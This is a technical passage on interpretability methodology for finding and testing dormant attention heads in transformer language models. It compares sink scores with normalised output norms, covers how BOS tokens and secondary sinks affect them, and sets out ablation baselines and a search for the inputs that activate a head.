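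$$\hat{s}_h = \frac{s_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}s_{h'}}$$

Typical output lengths can differ between layers, so a single threshold on raw length might pick out layers with short outputs instead of inactive heads. Dividing each head's output length by the layer average fixes this, but it makes the score relative to the other heads in the layer. If all the heads in a layer write almost nothing, they all score about 1 and none looks inactive. If one of 32 heads writes vectors of length 50 while the others write vectors of length 1, the layer average is about 2.5 and the other 31 heads each score about 0.4, although nothing about them is unusual.

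Dividing the sink score by its layer average seems a bad idea. In a layer where the average is 0.9, no head can have a normalised score above 1.11. In a layer where the average is 0.1, a head with a sink score of 0.3 gets a normalised score of 3, so it ranks above every head in the first layer even though it mostly attends elsewhere.

### Two invented heads

Suppose that, at a late position in a text, an ordinary value vector has length 1 and the average output norm in the layer is 0.5. Head A gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 0.1 over nine more tokens. All of its value vectors have length 1. Head B gives 0.1 of its attention to each of ten tokens, including the first, and all ten have value vectors of length 0.04.

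Head A's output has a length of at least $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, with the minimum reached if the other nine value vectors all point in the opposite direction to the first token's. Head B's output is an average of vectors of length 0.04, so it can't be longer than 0.04.

| | Head A | Head B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 2.30 |
| Length of the first token's value vector | 1 | 0.04 |
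| Output norm | 0.8 to 1 | at most 0.04 |
| Output norm divided by the layer average | 1.6 to 2 | at most 0.08 |

If these numbers are typical of the whole text, the sink score picks out head A at any threshold below 0.9 and passes over head B. Entropy also picks out head A, while the normalised output norm picks out head B instead.

Neither head is dormant, because head A has a larger output norm than the average head in its layer and head B has no sink. Showing that a head is dormant requires measuring both its output norm and its attention to a sink token, and the output norm is the one to start with.

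### How far the scores disagree

The scores disagree substantially in real models. The overlap between two scores is the number of heads that both pick out, divided by the number that at least one picks out. The highest overlap that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report on Llama-3.1-8B is 0.58, which means that two scores picking out equally many heads would share about 73% of them. Two papers could therefore report the same percentage of inactive heads in the same model but refer to quite different heads.

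The scores also differ in how well a threshold carries over between datasets. For OLMo-2, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the threshold at which each score picks out 15% of the heads. Across three datasets, the thresholds were 0.077, 0.265 and 0.109 for the sink score, and 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473 for the layer-normalised average output norm.

The sink score's threshold varies by a factor of more than three, while the output norm's varies by less than 10%. A sink threshold tuned on one dataset would select a very different share of heads on another. The lowest of the three sink thresholds, 0.077, is about what a head with even attention would score on a 64-token text. On a longer text, that score does indicate some preference for the first token, but far too little to count as dormancy.

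The output norm is stable partly because the normalisation fixes its average in every layer at 1. Even with a stable threshold, different heads could fall below it on different datasets.

A more serious problem is that a head can fall below these thresholds without being dormant. A head just below 0.457 still writes nearly half as much as the average head in its layer. In the first version of their paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a threshold and test values from 0.124 to 0.7. At the upper end of that range, the score picks out heads that merely write less than average. A removal test is needed to show whether the model can do without them.

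### Text length

Sink scores fall as texts get longer. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall too, and more so at higher thresholds. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B had sink scores above 0.8 on educational web pages of 30 to 3,000 tokens, but essentially none did on MMLU questions with five worked examples, which run to about 3,000 tokens. They suggest length as one explanation for the difference.

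Sok and colleagues put the decline down to the softmax, which makes the average weight per token shrink in proportion to $1/T$. But a strong sink declines more slowly than the average token. If all the other tokens have the same logit, doubling their number halves the ratio of the sink weight to the implicit gate, $\alpha_s/(1-\alpha_s)$:

| Sink weight before | After doubling the other tokens | Share of the original weight kept |
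| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 91% |

Only the weak sink roughly follows the $1/T$ rule. This fits the measurements of Sok and colleagues, in which the scores of heads averaging at least 0.6 fell more slowly with length than those of heads in general, and the scores of heads averaging at least 0.8 fell most slowly. They also found that the heads with high and nearly constant scores were mostly in the deeper layers, and they suggest that such heads partly counteract the effect of length. But some of the pattern follows from the arithmetic above, and some from selecting heads by their average score, since a head whose score collapses on long texts can't have a high average across lengths.

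A very high sink score on a short text is likely to stay about the same on a longer one, but a middling score is unlikely to. Sink rates are only comparable between texts of the same length, which is why Gu and colleagues fix the length.

The output norm has less of a built-in trend with text length. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored the heads of an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model as three texts grew towards 512 tokens. The share of heads with a high sink score fell steadily, while the share with a low normalised output norm fluctuated on very short texts and then settled. Three texts is a small sample, but the results suggest avoiding texts of only a few dozen tokens.

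### The BOS token

Whether the text starts with a BOS token can decide whether there are any sinks to find. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in several ways and measured the sink rate with and without BOS:

| Use of BOS in training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No separate BOS token | 65.10% | 65.15% |
| Always first in the context | 90.84% | 0.05% |
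| At the start of each document, with attention limited to that document | 83.33% | 50.24% |

Leaving BOS out of the second model's input also ruins its predictions, so that mistake is hard to overlook. It is easier to miss with the third model, where omitting BOS lowers the sink rate by 33 percentage points but raises validation loss only from 2.67 to 2.68.

It is safest to format texts as they were formatted in the model's training. Software that processes several texts at once often pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that the scoring code must ignore these. If the padding comes first, code that doesn't ignore it would measure attention to a dummy token instead of the sink.

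### Delimiters, secondary sinks and repeated tokens

The sink isn't always the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B uses the second token, while Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B have two sinks and divide attention between them once the second has appeared. A head that splits 0.9 of its attention evenly between two sinks gives each 0.45, so it falls below a threshold of 0.8 on the first token.

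Training data can move the sink too. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model with the same token always in second position, 69% of its heads had a sink there and none had one at the first token, so the model's standard sink rate is zero.

A better measure adds up the attention to all sinks. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sink positions, the total is

$$S_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\;\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S},\,s\le i}\alpha_{is}$$

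To find the members of $\mathcal{S}$, it helps to score each position separately, averaging only over the positions that can attend to it. Suppose a token 100 positions from the end of a 1,000-token text receives half the attention from the last 100 positions. Averaging over all 1,000 positions gives 0.05, which looks negligible, while averaging over the last 100 gives 0.5.

Some tokens act as sinks in only some layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 11 model families for tokens whose residual stream vectors point in almost the same direction as the BOS token's, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Besides sinks that form together with BOS in the early layers, it found secondary sinks, which mostly form in the middle layers, last for 2 to 22 layers, and attract less attention than BOS. They are often digits, spaces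 or punctuation marks. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen, for example, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text behaved normally until layer 22, where a feed-forward layer turned them into sinks. Their value vectors then became about as short as the BOS token's.

How much this matters depends on the model. In 30 long solutions to competition maths problems, Wong and colleagues counted no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1-8B, 75 in the DeepSeek model (2.5 per solution) and 33,727 in Qwen3-32B (about 1,100 per solution).

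They also found that attention to BOS is weakest in the middle layers, at about the depth where secondary sinks appear, and they suggest that these compensate. If so, low sink scores in the middle layers of such a model may partly reflect heads using other sinks rather than becoming active. The average output norm avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the sinks are.

The sink score can be even more misleading on artificial inputs. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama and Mistral models a single token repeated 64 times, the sink rate fell from over 90% to zero. These models don't add a position vector to each token's embedding, so every copy of the token has the same residual stream vector and therefore the same value vector. A head's output is that value vector however it divides its attention. Every copy also has the massive activations of a first token. Where those come with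 a drained value vector, the head still writes very little, even though its low sink score would classify it as active.

Random tokens cause a milder version of this, lowering the sink rate from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B and from 99% to 91% in LLaMA3-8B. Among natural texts, the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 was about the same across 17 domains, including code, legal documents and emails. This rate is a total across heads, so individual heads could still differ between domains.

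### Before or after the output matrix

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure a head's output before the output matrix because, they argue, the matrix mixes the heads and can make their contributions cancel. But the length of a head's output before the matrix doesn't show whether its contribution will cancel either.

Taking the norm before or after the matrix seems to make little difference to how many heads can be removed. In three models tested on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero an average of 8.6% of heads with the norm taken before the matrix and 8.3% with it taken after, while staying within 1% of the original accuracy. The better version varied by model, and the two versions may pick out different heads even though their totals are similar.

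Measuring after the matrix is cheap. If $z$ is the head's output as a row vector and $W$ is the head's part of the output matrix, then

$$\lVert zW\rVert^2 = z\,(WW^\top)\,z^\top$$

For a head with 128-dimensional outputs, $WW^\top$ is a 128-by-128 matrix that has to be computed only once, which avoids building the much longer residual stream vector at every position.

### A recommended default

The layer-normalised average output norm is the best default, with total attention to sinks as a second measurement. The norm reflects both attention and value vectors, it works wherever the sink is, and its threshold stayed nearly the same across the three datasets on OLMo-2. It should also work better than sink scores on models with a built-in way to attend to nothing, where Sok and colleagues expect those scores to be uniformly low.

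In practice:

1. Use natural texts of the kind the model will process, cut to one fixed length of at least several hundred tokens. Repeat the measurement at a second length.
2. Format the texts as in training, including any BOS token, and exclude padding.
3. Record each head's average output norm on each text, before the output matrix for comparison with published thresholds. Recompute it after the matrix for heads near the cut-off.
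4. Divide by the layer average, but keep the raw values to catch layers in which every head is quiet or one head dominates. Keep each head's largest output as well, since the average can hide rare activity.
5. Report the share of heads below 0.1, which is close to writing nothing, and the share below about 0.45 for comparison with the OLMo-2 figures. Both cut-offs are conventions, so a plot of all the scores is more informative than either.
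6. Among the heads with small outputs, call a head dormant on a text only if its total attention to sinks is also high, for example above 0.8. The rest are inactive for some other reason.

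## Checking by removal whether the picked heads matter

A small output norm or a high sink score makes a head a candidate for removal, but only an ablation shows what the model loses without that head. The result depends on what replaces the head's output, how many heads are removed at once, whether the same heads are removed for every input, and what baseline the damage is compared with.

### Replacing the output with zero or with its average

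A head's output on input $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over some reference texts and $\delta(x)$ is the rest. Zeroing removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and removes only $\delta(x)$. The head then still writes a constant vector, which carries no information about the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls mean ablation the conservative choice because it leaves that constant in place. *Thinking Sparks!* prefers zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in its pilot runs.

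The usual objection to zeroing is that later layers may never have met a zero there in training, so some of the damage could come from the unfamiliar value. This matters much less for a dormant head, whose output is already close to zero. In fact, the average can be the less natural value. Suppose a head writes a vector $u$ on a share $p$ of inputs and nothing on the others, so that its average is $pu$. The replacement then differs from the head's real output by these lengths:

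| Input | Zeroing | Mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head dormant | 0 | $p\lVert u\rVert$ |
| Head active | $\lVert u\rVert$ | $(1-p)\lVert u\rVert$ |

If a head is active half the time, mean ablation adds half of a full-strength output to inputs on which the head would have written nothing. Any damage on those inputs would come from the replacement, so zeroing is the better test of whether the model can do without a head on inputs where it is dormant. Mean ablation is a useful second test because some heads may write the same small vector on every input. If zeroing such a head does damage and mean ablation doesn't, the model needs only the constant vector from that head, and an engineer could keep that vector as a fixed bias.

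For components that aren't dormant, zero can be far from neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a component's activation $a$ on a statement with its activation $a'$ on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two and $v$ is the replacement, the size of the intervention is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component's activation is unchanged, at 0 the signal that separates true from false is gone, and at −1 the component has the activation for the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives $\lambda = -3$, well past the value of −1 for "false". Replacing it with the average of the two activations, 3, would give $\lambda = 0$.

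Zeroing and mean ablation can agree fairly well when the removed heads matter a lot. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had picked out for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation, and each figure varied by about 6 points between samples of the questions.

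Averages also need care. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes them separately for each token position and notes that, at a position only the longest prompt reaches, the "average" is that prompt's own activation. The paper does not ablate the BOS position, since heads may attend to it whenever no other token matches well. This precaution seems sensible in the early layers, which help build the sink, because zeroing their heads at every position could weaken the sink for all later layers.

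### Why heads that are harmless alone can be harmful together

Removing heads one at a time measures each head's individual effect, but these effects may not add up to the effect of removing the heads together, because small losses can accumulate unnoticed. If the right answer leads by 1.0 and each of 100 heads contributes 0.02 to that lead, removing any one head doesn't change the answer, but removing 51 does.

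*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a real case in models that take both images and text, where the image can conflict with what the model has learned. Removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. Single removals still shrank the original answer's lead. In PaliGemma 3B that share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the degree of overlap may not be the same in every model.

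Small outputs can add up as well. A hundred vectors of length 0.05 have a combined length of about 0.5 if their directions are unrelated, but 5 if they all point the same way.

Later components can also compensate for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when one attention layer was removed, another layer partly took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this effect on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three heads help to write the right name, whose score is on average 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as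 the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues call these backups "dormant", meaning only that removing one from the intact model changes little. Such a head need not attend to a sink token or have a small output. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can get identical values on any score, including output norm, that is based on the head's activation, its local gradient or its removal from the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup then ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model.

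Compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many heads in later layers, but removing these heads still had a small, noticeable effect. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other components switch on to compensate. They argue that some later components always counteract an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so removing the earlier component also removes the opposition. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal instead. They selected the components by the words each one promotes or suppresses, so the ratio may not hold more widely.

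On either account, removing one head at a time can understate what a head does. A head that attends to the sink in the intact model could also start attending to other tokens once other heads are removed, because their removal changes its input. It therefore makes sense to rescore the remaining heads after each round of removals.

### A new list for each input or a fixed one

The experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is partly protected against this problem. Their code scores each layer's heads and zeroes the ones past the threshold within a single run of the model, so it scores later layers with the earlier removals already in effect. If a later head writes more to compensate, its output norm rises and the code may leave it in place.

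A fixed list offers no such protection, but it is the right test for someone who wants to prune the model permanently. Choosing heads for each input instead estimates how much of the attention output that input needs. As implemented, choosing them this way doesn't make the model faster, because the code has to compute a head's output to get its norm before it can discard that output.

### Random and layer-matched baselines

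Removing a few heads from a large model often has very little effect, whichever heads they are. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024, the MMLU score fell by 0.21%, less than the spread between repeats. On GSM8K the drop was 5.99%, with a spread of 5.82 points. So if removing five heads chosen by a sink score doesn't hurt MMLU, that is almost no evidence for the score.

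The random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, since some layers matter more than others. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used this control on a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four chosen heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four others from that layer left it unchanged.

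Xu also removes every head in the affected layers to see how large the effect could be. This check matters even more for a claim that heads are unnecessary. If the score stays about the same without any of a layer's heads, the test can't show that any particular head there is dispensable for other purposes.

### The MMLU experiment on 14 models

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, with five worked examples before each question. They measured the heads on MMLU inputs using each of their 12 scores, and set seven thresholds per score, meant to select 0% to 30% of the heads in steps of five percentage points. At each threshold, they zeroed the heads past it, selecting them again for each input, and recorded the accuracy.

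The removable share is the highest percentage of heads, averaged over inputs, that could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's. For each model, the third column uses whichever of the other 11 scores did best.

| Model | Sink score | Best other score | Best score overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% | Sink score |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.87% | 13.04% | Normalised average output norm |
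| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% | Normalised average output norm |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% | Normalised average output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% | Normalised average output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.70% | 18.95% | Normalised average output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14% | 20.60% | Normalised average output norm |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% | Normalised average output norm |
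| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.43% | 14.42% | Normalised last-token output norm |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55% | 7.49% | Sink score |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.67% | 8.78% | Average output norm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% | Normalised average output norm |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13% | 5.76% | Normalised average value-vector length |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% | Sink score |
| Average | 4.61% | 12.18% | |

The sink score was ahead on three models, by at most 1.2 points, and far behind on many of the others. Most of the reported shares fall between the five-point steps, so they presumably come from interpolation. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little.

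The four OLMo-2 models, which are all versions of one model, account for much of the gap. The sink score works poorly on them because they have a second sink and the score measures only attention to the first token. Without them, the averages are 5.9% for the sink score and 10.3% for the best other score, which shrinks the gap from 7.6 points to 4.4. A fairer test would use total attention to all sinks.

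The comparison also favours the third column, because that column reports the best of 11 scores, chosen using the same questions that measure success. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the plain average output norm reached 8.78%, but the normalised version, which did best on most models, reached 7.29%. Someone who chose one score in advance would average less than 12.18%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared every score with zeroing heads uniformly at random, which doesn't control for how many heads are removed from each layer. This is a weakness for the sink score because, with its threshold set to pick out 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, it selected over 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU inputs. Some of the damage might come from removing so many heads from one layer, rather than from choosing the wrong heads.

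They repeated the experiment on two easier formats, each with two possible answers:

| Test | Sink score, average | Best other score, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, four answers | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| WinoGrande, on what pronouns refer to | 6.90% | 14.45% |
| PIQA, on everyday physics | 10.01% | 21.38% |

The other scores do better on average each time, and those averages are more trustworthy than the results for single models, which can be erratic. On PIQA, the share of heads that could be removed using the sink score was 0.00% for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.30% for its instruction-tuned version. The same paper found that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of head scores, so it seems unlikely that tuning made a third of the heads unnecessary.

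The 12.18% is also specific to the 1% margin. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so one percentage point is about 140 answers. That is a net change, since answers that go from wrong to right cancel out others that go from right to wrong. All three tests read the answer from a single run of the model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test longer generated text. They note that wrongly zeroing one head there can spoil everything that follows.

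The 12.18% figure is also not the share of dormant heads, since the thresholds include heads with sizeable outputs and heads without a sink. The experiment does show that, on a typical MMLU question, these models can lose roughly a tenth of their heads' outputs with little change in accuracy, and that attention to the first token is often a poor way to find those heads.

### Removing the sink's value vector or the sink token

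Three interventions that sound similar do very different things to a head with 95% of its attention on the sink:

| Intervention | What the head then writes |
| --- | --- |
| Zero the head's output | Nothing |
| Zero the sink's value vector | 5% of the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors |
| Remove the sink token from the text | All of that weighted average, unless another token becomes the sink |

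When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in two Qwen3 models, the damage varied enormously between tests:

| Model and test | Original | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed in heads with sink scores above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 74.97 | 61.02 | 76.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, BoolQ | 86.73 | 76.48 | 86.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.64 | 87.57 | 87.87 |
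| Qwen3-8B, ARC | 68.96 | 69.82 | 67.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 74.67 | 79.05 |

The paper calls the damage from zeroing in all heads negligible. That is fair for Qwen3-14B, whose average over nine tests fell by one point, but not for Qwen3-8B. Testing only on GSM8K would not have revealed the drop on MMLU.

The last column is stronger evidence for treating a strong sink's value vector as zero if many heads exceed 0.75, because changing only a handful of heads might have no effect anyway. A good control would be to zero the first token's value vector in the same number of heads with low sink scores, drawn from the same layers.

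Removing the sink token does nearly the opposite of removing dormant heads. If a head put 95% of its attention on the sink, all of its attention now goes to the other tokens, so their contribution to its output becomes 20 times larger. Unless another token becomes the sink, every dormant head's output from the other tokens is amplified at once.

This probably explains why the small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always as the first token did so badly without it. Its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means its perplexity rose from about 15 to 1,900. In a variant that also limited attention to one document at a time, loss rose from 2.67 to 7.78. But a model trained without a fixed BOS token had almost the same loss with or without one (2.69 against 2.70), because whichever token came first served as the sink.

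So a large loss from removing BOS isn't evidence that the heads attending to it are needed. Sok and colleagues similarly suggest that the sink token can be important to the whole model even if some of the heads that rely on it are expendable.

### Common errors and how they show

- Zeroing the wrong numbers. The output matrix mixes all the heads in a layer, so zeroing a head-sized slice of the layer's final output removes a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code. In GPT-2 small, the wrong effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The zeroing has to happen before the output matrix, and a short test can confirm that only the chosen head's slice has changed there.
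- Using a test with no room to move. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic questions, so by accuracy every head looked unnecessary. On a copying task it got 99.5%, where a removal can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer still moves in both situations. Perplexity can reveal hidden damage too: when Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B, its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55 while its average accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%.
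- Choosing heads and testing them on the same examples. The effect then shrinks or vanishes on new ones. Huang chose five heads on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others, where removing one cost 0.412 in log-probability on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. That effect held up, but a hint that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic weakened in a larger run, with the p-value rising from 0.078 to 0.274.
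- Leaving out the BOS token. Checking the intact model's score against a published one catches this before any head is removed.
- Reporting the intended share of heads instead of the actual one. Sink-score thresholds carry over badly between datasets, so two accuracy figures that seem comparable may come from removing different numbers of heads. The code should count the heads that it zeroes on each input.
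- Adding up single-head results. If the joint damage is much larger than the sum, as with the backups in GPT-2 small, the heads duplicate or compensate for one another, and a list of individually harmless heads isn't a list of heads to delete.

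## Looking for the inputs on which a dormant head becomes active

If a model answers MMLU questions just as well without a dormant head, the head may be conditionally dormant, meaning it becomes active on other inputs, such as code. Or it may be permanently dormant, meaning it writes almost nothing on any input the model will receive in use.

A head can also be active without being necessary. *APP* (2025), a paper on finding the heads behind a particular task, calls a head context-sensitive if its distinctive attention pattern appears only when the text contains a certain token pattern. An induction head is an example, because it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so has nothing to copy in a text without repeats. A previous-token head is not context-sensitive, since it attends to the preceding token in every text. Either kind can be essential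 to a task, but a context-sensitive head can also become active without changing the model's answer, perhaps because another head writes the same thing.

### A head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code

The clearest case of a conditionally dormant head is layer 16 head 25 of Llama 2-7B (counting from zero). Guo and colleagues ran the model on text from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of RedPajama, an open collection of training data. In three random samples from each, the head attended mostly to a sink token on Wikipedia text and to various other tokens on GitHub text. When they zeroed the head, the model's loss rose substantially on GitHub text and hardly at all on Wikipedia text.

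The ablation makes this much better evidence than the attention maps alone. But the head presumably responds to something more specific than "code", such as indentation, brackets or repeated variable names. GitHub also contains README files written in prose, and some Wikipedia articles contain code. Testing the head on both kinds of text would help separate the effect of the source from that of the actual trigger.

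Guo and colleagues describe two more heads from the same layer. Head 28 shows roughly the reverse of head 25's pattern. It is more dormant on GitHub and more active on Wikipedia, so a test on code alone would make it look unnecessary. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they saw no difference between the two sources. This case is more worrying, because anyone comparing domain averages would conclude that head 20 behaves the same everywhere.

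They say many heads in the model depend on context in this way. That may well be right, but three chosen examples out of 1,024 heads can't show how many do.

### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

The exact token that triggers one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B is known. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), an earlier paper led by Barbero, gives the example of a text with four tokens: BOS, "I", an apostrophe and "m". The head attends to the apostrophe at "m" and to BOS at the other tokens.

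An apostrophe directly before the current token gets an attention logit of about 7, BOS gets about 2, and everything else gets between 0 and −12. Since $e^7$ is about 1,100 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, a preceding apostrophe gets more than 99% of the attention in a short text. Without one, BOS has the highest logit and the head is dormant.

The dormant state is the more fragile of the two. Suppose the other tokens all have a logit of −6, the middle of their range:

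| Other tokens, all at −6 | BOS weight without a preceding apostrophe | Apostrophe weight when there is one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 8,000 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

On a very long text, the head could attend less to BOS even with no trigger present, so a drop in sink weight is a reason to look for a trigger but does not prove that there is one.

The preference for BOS comes largely from a single pair of coordinates. Gemma encodes position by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key, some quickly and some slowly. In one slow pair, the queries of ordinary tokens are all close to $(-4.1, 11.3)$, their keys are close to $(11.2, -3.5)$, and the BOS key is close to $(-2.5, 1.3)$. The products are

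$$(-4.1)(11.2)+(11.3)(-3.5)\approx -85.5, \qquad (-4.1)(-2.5)+(11.3)(1.3)\approx 24.9$$

Attention divides these by 16, the square root of the head's 256 dimensions, so this pair adds about 1.6 to the logit of BOS and subtracts about 5.3 from the logits of other tokens. The fast pairs, which change a lot from one position to the next, let the head detect an apostrophe in the previous position. The slow pair rotates by only about a quarter turn over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens, but according to the paper, the mechanism should break down in long enough texts.

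In their later paper, Barbero and colleagues compare this head to an if-else statement. The comparison fits the head's attention and value vectors, but those don't show how removing the head would affect the model. Zeroing the head and measuring the model's loss just after apostrophes would show that effect.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* uses both the code head and the apostrophe head as real examples of the behaviour it analyses. Its proof confirms that such a head needs both a sink and full-sized value vectors for ordinary tokens, so the size of the value vectors is a clue that is easy to check. If a dormant head's value vectors are tiny for every token, in every kind of text, the head is more likely to be permanently dormant. However, the theorem covers a simple one-layer model, and a head with full-sized value vectors may still be permanently dormant,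 because those vectors could be left over from early in training.

### How rare use disappears in an average

Suppose a model needs a head on 1 token in 200, and that removing the head costs 1 nat on each of those tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms. Losing one means that the right token gets about 37% of its former probability.) If the removal changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by

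$$\frac{1}{200}\times 1 = 0.005$$

That would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.05, which most people would ignore.

Benchmark accuracy can also hide the effect of removing a head that matters on only a few inputs. If a model answered 1 MMLU question in 200 correctly only with the head, removing it would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, well within a margin of one point.

Both calculations assume that the test contains the trigger as often as the model's normal input does, but triggers tend to cluster. Suppose the head matters on 1 token in 10 of code and never on prose, and code makes up 5% of the model's input. That is again 1 token in 200 overall, but removing the head raises the loss on code by 0.1 and leaves the loss on prose unchanged, so even a very large test would miss the damage if it contained only prose.

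If the text does contain the trigger, the amount needed depends mostly on the design of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of measurements is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured differences. Suppose that the cost of removal varies by 1 nat between trigger tokens, that it varies by 0.1 around zero on other tokens, and that ordinary loss varies by 2 nats from token to token:

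| Test | $\Delta$ | $s$ | Text needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact and ablated model on different texts | 0.005 | 2.83 | 2.5 million tokens each |
| Intact and ablated model on the same text | 0.005 | 0.14 | 6,200 tokens |
| Same text, trigger tokens only | 1 | 1 | 8 triggers, or about 1,600 tokens |

Comparing the two models token by token on the same text is worth doing, and knowing what activates the head helps further. The formula assumes tokens are independent, but they aren't, so a real test needs more text than the formula gives.

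When the trigger is unknown, the variety of the text searched matters more than its length. A random sample of 300 documents has about a 95% chance of including at least one from a category that makes up 1% of the collection. If a head is never active on $n$ independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than $3/n$ of all such tokens. With 30,000 tokens, that means fewer than 1 in 10,000. Measurement can only set a limit like this, not prove that a head is permanently dormant, and the limit applies only to text like the sample.

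### Searching for a trigger

A practical search could go like this:

1. Run the model on many kinds of text, including several programming languages, mathematics, tables, dialogue, languages other than English, and long documents followed by a question. Cut them to the same length.
2. Record each head's total sink weight and output norm at every token. Check which tokens are sinks in each kind of text. Guo and colleagues suggest that delimiters carry more meaning in code than in prose, so attention to a semicolon in a program may not be sink attention at all.
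3. For each quiet head, collect the tokens where its sink weight drops and its output is largest. Take only a few from each document, or one odd file may fill the list.
4. State the trigger as a rule that a program can check, such as "the previous token is an apostrophe". On new text, measure how often the head becomes active when the rule applies, and how much of its activity the rule covers.
5. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the trigger. *APP* makes this kind of comparison between clean prompts and corrupted ones that lack the token pattern.
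6. Zero the head separately on text with and without the trigger, alongside random heads from the same layer. Measure the loss on later tokens as well, because later layers can use what the head wrote at the trigger.

The result could be any of these:

| Head becomes active | Zeroing it does damage | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Conditionally dormant, and the model needs it |
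| Yes | No | Other components do the same work, or the test doesn't depend on it |
| No | No | Permanently dormant, or the trigger is missing from the text |
| No | Yes | The model depends on the head's small output, which mean ablation can check |

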